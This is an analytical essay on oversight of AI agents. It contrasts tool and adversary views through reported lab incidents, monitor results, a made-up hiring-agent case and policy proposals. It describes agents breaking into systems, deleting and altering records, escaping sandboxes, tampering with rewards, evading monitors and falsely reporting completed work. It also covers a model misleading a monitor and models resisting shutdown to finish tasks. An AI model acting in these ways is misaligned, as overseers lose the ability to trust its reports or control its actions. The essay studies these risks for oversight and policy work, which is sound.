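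Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated and the attack as harmless. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, so the model apparently misled the monitor unintentionally. A hiring agent's stated reasons could similarly mislead a recruiter who relies on them.

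Evidence from several companies is scarcer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the agents used internally by four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of that assessment, lists about 25 deceptive incidents out of 44 but no long-term pursuit of power. This proportion doesn't measure how often agents deceive in everyday work, because such lists include only events in which something went wrong. If the summary is accurate, agents can give false accounts of their work without having a long-term plan. The tool picture fits such agents poorly because their supervisors depend on those accounts, and the adversarial-agent picture overstates how far ahead they plan.

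### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rates the danger of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to cause harm unnoticed. It also thinks a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone noticing. It expects safeguards to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is known to the company or appears only in certain situations. If a model were misaligned throughout without anyone knowing, Anthropic thinks safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

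The report also judges that customers' use is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than Anthropic's internal use. This favours ordinary deployers, though catastrophic harm is much more serious than unfairly rejecting a job applicant.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

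METR's reviewers relied on what the models could not yet do, which is the kind of reassurance a safety team would seek if it suspected an adversary. Like Google's earlier safety argument about Gemini, this reassurance stops holding as models improve. The reviewers found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to confidently rule out that its models were adversaries, but they did not conclude that the models were.

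Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had much greater access for a later review of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to take more of the later review on trust.

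More access would not solve everything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" developers is premature because companies seldom make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. For example, it is hard to tell whether training has made a model better behaved or only better at alignment benchmarks.

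Experience with Opus 4.6 shows why an absence of known incidents should be treated with caution. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on that model in March, it gave some weight to weeks of public use without a major incident. An early version of the model had already broken into other organisations' systems during an evaluation in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. The January test ran without the usual safeguards, so it does not contradict the record in public use, but it shows that a developer can miss a serious incident in its own logs for seven months. In its June progress report, METR (2026) favours reviewing a whole company at regular intervals over reviewing each model once at release. Regular reviews would give reviewers a chance to consider incidents that are discovered late.

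### Incidents that nobody reports

California's SB 53 should eventually make the record depend less on what companies choose to disclose. It directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first report is not due until 2027, so there is no official summary yet to compare with developers' disclosures.

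Even a complete summary would probably leave out Anthropic's four intrusions, because no one was injured and the company found no deception aimed at its controls. It would be more likely to include the attempts by OpenAI's agents to alter their records, provided those attempts showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

For now, the public hears about most incidents only if a developer looks for them and decides to publish. Anthropic began looking because OpenAI had done so first, and it encouraged other labs to do the same. A company that never looked would have fewer incidents on record than either. Lowenstein Sandler reasonably cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

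The known cases also come largely from coding and hacking, where actions leave detailed logs and a victim may notice the damage. If a hiring agent wrongly rejects qualified applicants, its list of rejections looks like any other, and the applicants may never suspect anything. There could therefore be many more incidents of this kind than the public record contains.

Anthropic's change of mind about Mythos 5 shows that intent is difficult to establish even in a well-documented case. Successful concealment would leave no record. The searches are evidence against frequent, clumsy concealment, which would sometimes get caught, but they are much weaker evidence against rare, skilful concealment.

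### The over-eager agent

On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president urged policymakers to rely on facts about what people have observed from AI systems. "Attack" fairly describes what happened to the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted, but the word is misleading about the cause, because the model was trying to solve the exercise it had been set.

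Most of the serious cases fit a third description, the *over-eager agent*, better than either the tool or the adversary picture. Such an agent takes its goal from the people it works for and pursues it further than they allow. It may work around the limits its users set, which a tool in the first picture would not do. But it does not oppose anyone for the sake of opposing them, and it lacks the separate aim that a deceptive adversary needs to protect.

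The laboratory results are partly consistent with this. When Google DeepMind examined why models resisted shutdown, it found that they were trying to finish their task, and the Gemini agents that sent thousands of requests to a real website were looking for answers their operators had demanded. None of the incidents described here resembles the blackmail in Anthropic's test, which was set in a fictional company. The tests also missed behavior that did occur, since Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal what Mythos 5 would do. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

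An over-eager agent can also have strategic faults. Mythos 5 had kept to its assigned goal, but when Anthropic questioned it about the incident, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. A supervisor who asked such an agent whether it had harmed anyone could get a less candid answer than it would give in private.

Over-eagerness can also lead a model to work against its controllers. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. It did all this to get high scores. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the same hacking simulations behaved as badly, but the experiment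 shows how an agent could come to act against its controllers without any goal beyond success at its task.

Some of the remedies are simple. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that a task has a solution and to specify which systems the model may access. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that may be false, such as "You do not have internet access". An employer could likewise tell a hiring agent not to contact an applicant's current employer, rather than tell it that it has no way to. Clear limits would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, which usually held back when it detected signs that it lacked permission. Mythos 5 continued despite much stronger signs, so it would have needed a sandbox it could not escape.

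## One hiring agent under both pictures, and proposals to combine them

Suppose a supermarket chain replaces its ranking program with an agent built on a frontier model. The agent searches job sites for candidates, invites them to apply, screens the applications, asks follow-up questions by chat and sends about 2,000 rejections a week. The chain can pay one person to supervise it for 20 hours a week. Two experienced recruiters, Maria and Tom, could do the job. Maria thinks of the agent as a tool, and Tom thinks it might deceive him. This example, including its numbers, is made up to compare the drawbacks of the two pictures.

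### Buying the agent

Maria asks the software firm for error rates broken down by age, sex and country of education. She then runs the agent on 200 old applications and compares its choices with those of the chain's best recruiters. The trial takes her a week and would probably expose an agent that misreads foreign diplomas, but it reveals little about the agent's other work, such as whom it invites to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act's own performance measures of accuracy, consistency and robustness are also poorly suited to agents. Maria assumes that the agent will behave at work as it did in the trial, so she doesn't ask what it can access. It comes with access to the whole recruitment mailbox and permission to edit its own activity log.

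Tom starts by asking for a separate account for the agent that cannot delete messages, and for the mail server and document store to keep records that the agent cannot change. He also asks the model's developer for the results of its deception tests. The software firm needs six weeks to make the changes, and the developer, which has no contract with the chain, refers him to its published safety report. Tom now knows a good deal about what the agent could do undetected but very little about whether it chooses good store managers, since a model that passed every deception test could still mark down foreign diplomas.

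### Daily supervision

Maria spends her 20 hours reading rejected applications. At five minutes each, she gets through 240 a week, or 12 per cent, and corrects the mistakes she finds. She chooses those whose stated reasons look doubtful, so she seldom reads a rejection that the agent has explained convincingly.

Tom spends 15 hours comparing the agent's reports with the mail server's records and submitting fake applications to see what happens to them. That leaves him time to read 60 real applications. He picks them at random after the letters have gone out, so his sample is harder to predict than Maria's, but it is also much smaller. If 1 per cent of all rejections are mistaken, a random sample of 60 will contain no mistakes about 55 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for a random sample of 240. Most of Tom's checks test whether the agent did what it reported, so they miss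 an unfair rejection that the agent reports honestly.

Neither recruiter sees the people whom the agent never invited, because those people leave no application to read.

### An unexplained pattern of rejections

After two months, the agent is rejecting 30 per cent of applicants with a career gap at the chat stage, compared with 15 per cent of other applicants. About 400 people with a career gap apply each week. The rates differ because the agent has started rejecting anyone who doesn't answer its questions within 24 hours, as quick replies help it fill posts sooner. People who look after children or elderly parents tend to answer later. Nobody gave the agent the 24-hour rule, and each rejection looks reasonable by itself.

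Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe a similar failure in an imaginary secretary agent for the head of a research group. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a scheduling conflict. Over a week, though, it turns down mostly students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice, and the head of the group would be dismayed to learn this.

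Maria looks for an ordinary cause. She asks the agent why it rejected these applicants, gets the correct answer and confirms it from the message times. The software firm extends the deadline to a week, and Maria reopens the affected applications. This all takes a few days. But she assumes the problem is solved and doesn't check whether the agent finds another way to favour quick repliers, such as offering interviews only for the next morning.

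Tom suspects that the agent is hiding its real criteria. He discounts its explanation, because a deceptive system would also have one ready, and keeps it running in the hope of catching it in a deception. He pays a consultant and, after six weeks, establishes that the logs are accurate and that the agent has tampered with nothing. The 24-hour rule is still in place. Because of it, the agent has rejected about 60 more people with career gaps each week than it would have at everyone else's rejection rate, or about 360 over the investigation.

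This is the main harm of treating a merely faulty system as hostile. Tom concentrated on guarding against deception and didn't examine the bias. From the accurate log, he learned only that the agent had reported its unfair decisions honestly. His investigation also had no clear end, because finding no evidence of deception couldn't rule out a skilful deceiver. He could have avoided much of this by deciding in advance what findings would satisfy him, and by first comparing rejection rates between groups. That comparison takes an afternoon and is worth making whatever the cause turns out to be.

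### A log that contradicts the agent's report

In its weekly report, the agent states that it read all 2,000 rejected applications in full, but the document store shows that it opened 1,300. This is the most realistic of the four moments. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and others, who tried to make live agents misbehave and recorded eleven kinds of failure. In one, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not.

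The discrepancy could have several causes. The document store may have failed to record some of the reading, or the agent may have counted failed downloads as finished. Training may also have rewarded the agent for reporting that it had done the work, whether or not it had.

Maria reports a bug and has the agent reread the other 700 applications, which quickly helps people whose applications it may have rejected without reading. She doesn't ask whether the false reports are more common when the agent expects nobody to check. If she had bought the agent, she might never have noticed the problem, because she would have relied on a log that the agent could edit.

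Tom copies the records, withdraws the agent's permission to send letters and runs a month-long test in which he tells the agent in advance that he will audit the applications for half of the stores. If it skips 35 per cent of applications in both halves, the fault is probably independent. If it skips 5 per cent where it expects an audit and 35 per cent elsewhere, the fault is strategic. The second result would not prove an intention to deceive, because the announcement might remind the agent to be careful, but Tom would know not to rely on announced audits. In the meantime, his colleagues have to send 2,000 letters a week themselves and stores wait longer for staff, although an engineer could have found the problem in an hour if the document store was at fault.

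Some of Tom's precautions would have helped Maria too. A record that the agent cannot edit exposes ordinary mistakes as well as lies, and it needs little upkeep once it is in place. His weekly investigations are harder to justify, because they take time he could have spent reading applications.

### Setting rules before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues want to avoid both approving every action, which defeats the purpose of having an agent, and reviewing only the totals, which may reveal a harmful pattern too late. They propose *anticipatory oversight*, in which the person in charge writes down the terms of the job before the agent starts. The document, which they call a normative agenda, covers four things:

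- the purposes of the work
- what the agent may and may not do
- what it should take into account when the rules don't settle a case
- when it must hand the decision to a person

The chain's agenda might allow the agent to reject people who lack a required licence but not people who reply late. It might also require the agent to stop if one group's rejection rate rises five percentage points above another's. The gap in the example was 15 points, so this rule would have stopped the agent early if somebody had thought to include career gaps. Otherwise, the supervisor would have to notice the pattern when inspecting the results and then revise the agenda. Baum and colleagues expect to repeat this cycle many times, since people often discover what they care about only when they see it neglected.

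The proposal adapts principal-agent theory from economics, which studies how someone can delegate work to a person who knows more about it and wants something different, such as a salesperson who cares more about commission than about customers. Baum and colleagues keep the theory's methods, including limits on authority and duties to report, but replace its assumption of rival interests with the assumption that an AI agent may have "inherited or developed dispositions that diverge from the agenda". This describes the 24-hour rule well, because the agent gained nothing from rejecting carers and a bonus would not have changed its behaviour.

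This keeps the tool picture's assumption that the system has no interests opposed to its user's, but not the assumption that checking separate outputs will reveal its faults. To rely on it, the chain would need evidence that the agent's behaviour follows the agenda. The chain could change the reply deadline for half of its stores and use the mail server's records to see whether rejections changed at those stores and not at the others.

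The proposal is weakest against an agent that misreports its work. Inspection relies partly on the agent's justifications for its choices, and an agent that falsely reported reading 700 applications could also write reasons that match the agenda. Baum and colleagues include safeguards that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as sandboxes and automatic alarms. These can limit what the agent does, but they can't show whether its stated reasons are the real ones.

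Baum and colleagues also warn that agendas and inspection records could become "oversight theatre". They say their framework needs further work before it covers a principal that is an institution, as nearly every employer is, and they doubt that current agents meet their technical requirements. They conclude that companies should postpone using a high-risk agent that needs anticipatory oversight but cannot support it. They leave open whether using it anyway would breach Article 14.

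One part of their argument applies whichever picture is right. They hold that the person in charge owes an explanation to anyone harmed, even if that person was not at fault and even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent decided. Those in the chain might justify the 24-hour rule, offer an excuse or apologise, but they could not refuse to answer on the grounds that the agent had acted unexpectedly.

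### Agents that obey the law

The danger can also come from the person giving the orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that such an agent would refuse to do something illegal even if it served the interests of the person it worked for. The proposal compares these agents to human employees and representatives, who keep their own duty to obey the law when they act for somebody else. If a store manager told the hiring agent to reject every applicant who might soon have a baby, a tool would comply, but a law-following agent would refuse.

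This gives up the tool picture's idea that a system simply serves its user. Like the adversarial-agent picture, it accepts that a system might act against its users' wishes, but it treats this as desirable when those users want to break the law. Tom might find it hard to tell a lawful refusal from resistance, so he should check whether the agent refuses openly and still lets people stop or retrain it. An agent that pretended to follow the manager's order while secretly keeping the women on the shortlist would be deceiving its employer, even if it did so for a good cause.

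The evidence would have to include tests in which somebody orders the agent to break the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for this kind of verification before governments entrust agents with official powers. Evaluation awareness complicates these tests too, because an agent might obey the law more carefully when it suspects it is being tested.

A more basic difficulty is that the law often doesn't determine whether a single decision, taken alone, is lawful. EU equality law prohibits practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them. If most applicants with career gaps are women, the 24-hour rule might be unlawful. But that depends on figures for all applicants and on the employer's reasons, so an agent considering one late reply would see nothing illegal.

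*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes the related objection that conduct that is harmless from a person may be harmful at the speed and scale of AI. One recruiter who ignored late replies would affect a few people, while the agent affects applicants to every store.

O'Keefe and colleagues call their own account "only a first step". More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to develop it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions without claiming a consensus.

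### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of the tool picture in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect people to keep control of AI through methods much like those used for other technologies, but they don't want a person to approve every action it takes. They argue that the approver usually becomes a rubber stamp, or that the product loses out to a less safe competitor.

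They prefer methods from engineering and computer security, such as circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it passes a safety threshold, and *least privilege*, which gives a program access only to what its task requires. Tom asked for similar protections when he bought the agent, so their version of the tool picture includes protections that also work against an adversary.

Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They expect AI to help detect it and point out that developers can examine a system's internals. They also argue that nobody will give a system important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted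 it with anything more serious.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk is zero. It argues that if AI is normal technology, entrenched discrimination and similar social harms are far more important than this risk. The applicants with career gaps would have been better off if Tom had shared that priority.

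The argument from a gradual track record is persuasive for independent faults, such as the robot's, but much weaker for strategic ones. A hiring agent that behaves better when it expects a check could do well in a closely watched trial at 20 stores and worse when the chain extends it to the rest. To rely on the trial, the chain would need evidence that the agent behaves the same way unwatched. It would also need to know that methods of detecting deception are keeping up with the models. AISI found that models are becoming harder to monitor, which is a reason for doubt.

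Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that market forces will be the main way people stay in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. Their own examples suggest that market pressure will work less well in hiring. They argue that it works in transport, where people can trace an accident to a company's product and the company's reputation suffers at once, but that it failed with social media, where harm is much harder to attribute. Hiring is more like social media, because a rejected applicant seldom knows whether the agent made a mistake. Since Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to fill such gaps, this is a reason to strengthen the rules on hiring rather than to reject their whole approach.

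*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. People with opposite pictures of AI can therefore sometimes support the same measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves doubt that policymakers can find a compromise between the two worldviews. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help contain a dangerous system, but it would also concentrate power. That conflict arises when governments decide who may have the models, but hardly when a supermarket decides whether its agent may edit a log. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that both sides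 support. Kapoor and Narayanan's (2026) *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, presents their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

### Suspicion in proportion to capability and access

The chain could also use both pictures and decide how far to apply each one by asking what the model could do unnoticed and what this particular agent can reach. Article 14's requirement of proportionate oversight and the Code's capability-based risk tiers already contain parts of this idea. For the hiring agent, the result might look like this:

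| What the agent may do | Check for ordinary faults | Added precaution against concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Rank applications | Compare results between groups and read a sample | Choose the sample after the ranking is final |
| Write to candidates and reject them | Hold each rejection for a day so that a person can stop it | Keep the mail records where the agent cannot change them |
| Change its own settings or permissions | Have an engineer approve each change | Withhold this access if the model might evade monitoring |

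The chain can list the agent's access itself, but it has to rely on developers and outside testers for evidence about the model's abilities. That evidence can go out of date as soon as the software firm switches to a newer model. It may also understate the model's abilities if the model deliberately did badly in the tests.

Capability is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. A chain based only on capability would apply more precautions to Claude Mythos 5.2 than to Mythos 5, which is less capable but behaves worse. Relying on capability is still defensible, because a developer can measure what a model can do more easily than it can rule out a hidden tendency.

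The more serious objection is that an agent with little access can still do a lot of harm. One that only ranks CVs cannot send an email or alter a log, but it can treat thousands of people unfairly. If the chain reduced all its checks because it was less suspicious of the agent, it would repeat Tom's mistake in another form and leave the bias unexamined. Low access is a good reason to reduce safeguards against concealment, but not comparisons of results between groups.

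### The UK's call for human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want, and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others are openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

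The first guardrail resembles Article 14 in relying on people to notice a fault and intervene. It therefore describes a supervised tool, but as a goal rather than a fact. The word "retain" implies that people have control now and could lose it. Burnham worried mainly that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The announcement does not mention models that deceive people or resist shutdown.

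People can lose control without either. The House of Lords Library, drawing on the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, distinguishes active from passive loss of control, and the passive kind could occur if people stopped exercising appropriate oversight. A supermarket chain that no longer read any rejected applications would be a small example. Burnham's warning about development with little or no human involvement fits the passive kind at least as well as the active one.

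The advice behind the announcement is more compatible with seeing AI as a potential adversary. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which AISI's leaders told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. That could describe a model that hides its aims or one that is merely unreliable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is similarly ambiguous. It distinguishes frontier AI from "conventional tools" because frontier AI can serve many purposes, not because it might have aims of its own, but it also reports that agents have broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards.

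The letter also suggests the most serious objection to Burnham's principle, that nobody knows how to guarantee it by making models reliably obedient. Governments could still get closer to it by limiting what AI systems can access and requiring records that the systems cannot alter. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. If those standards let a developer show that it "can tell" when a system is going wrong by using only tests that the system could recognise as tests, the standards will protect people against ordinary faults but not concealed ones.
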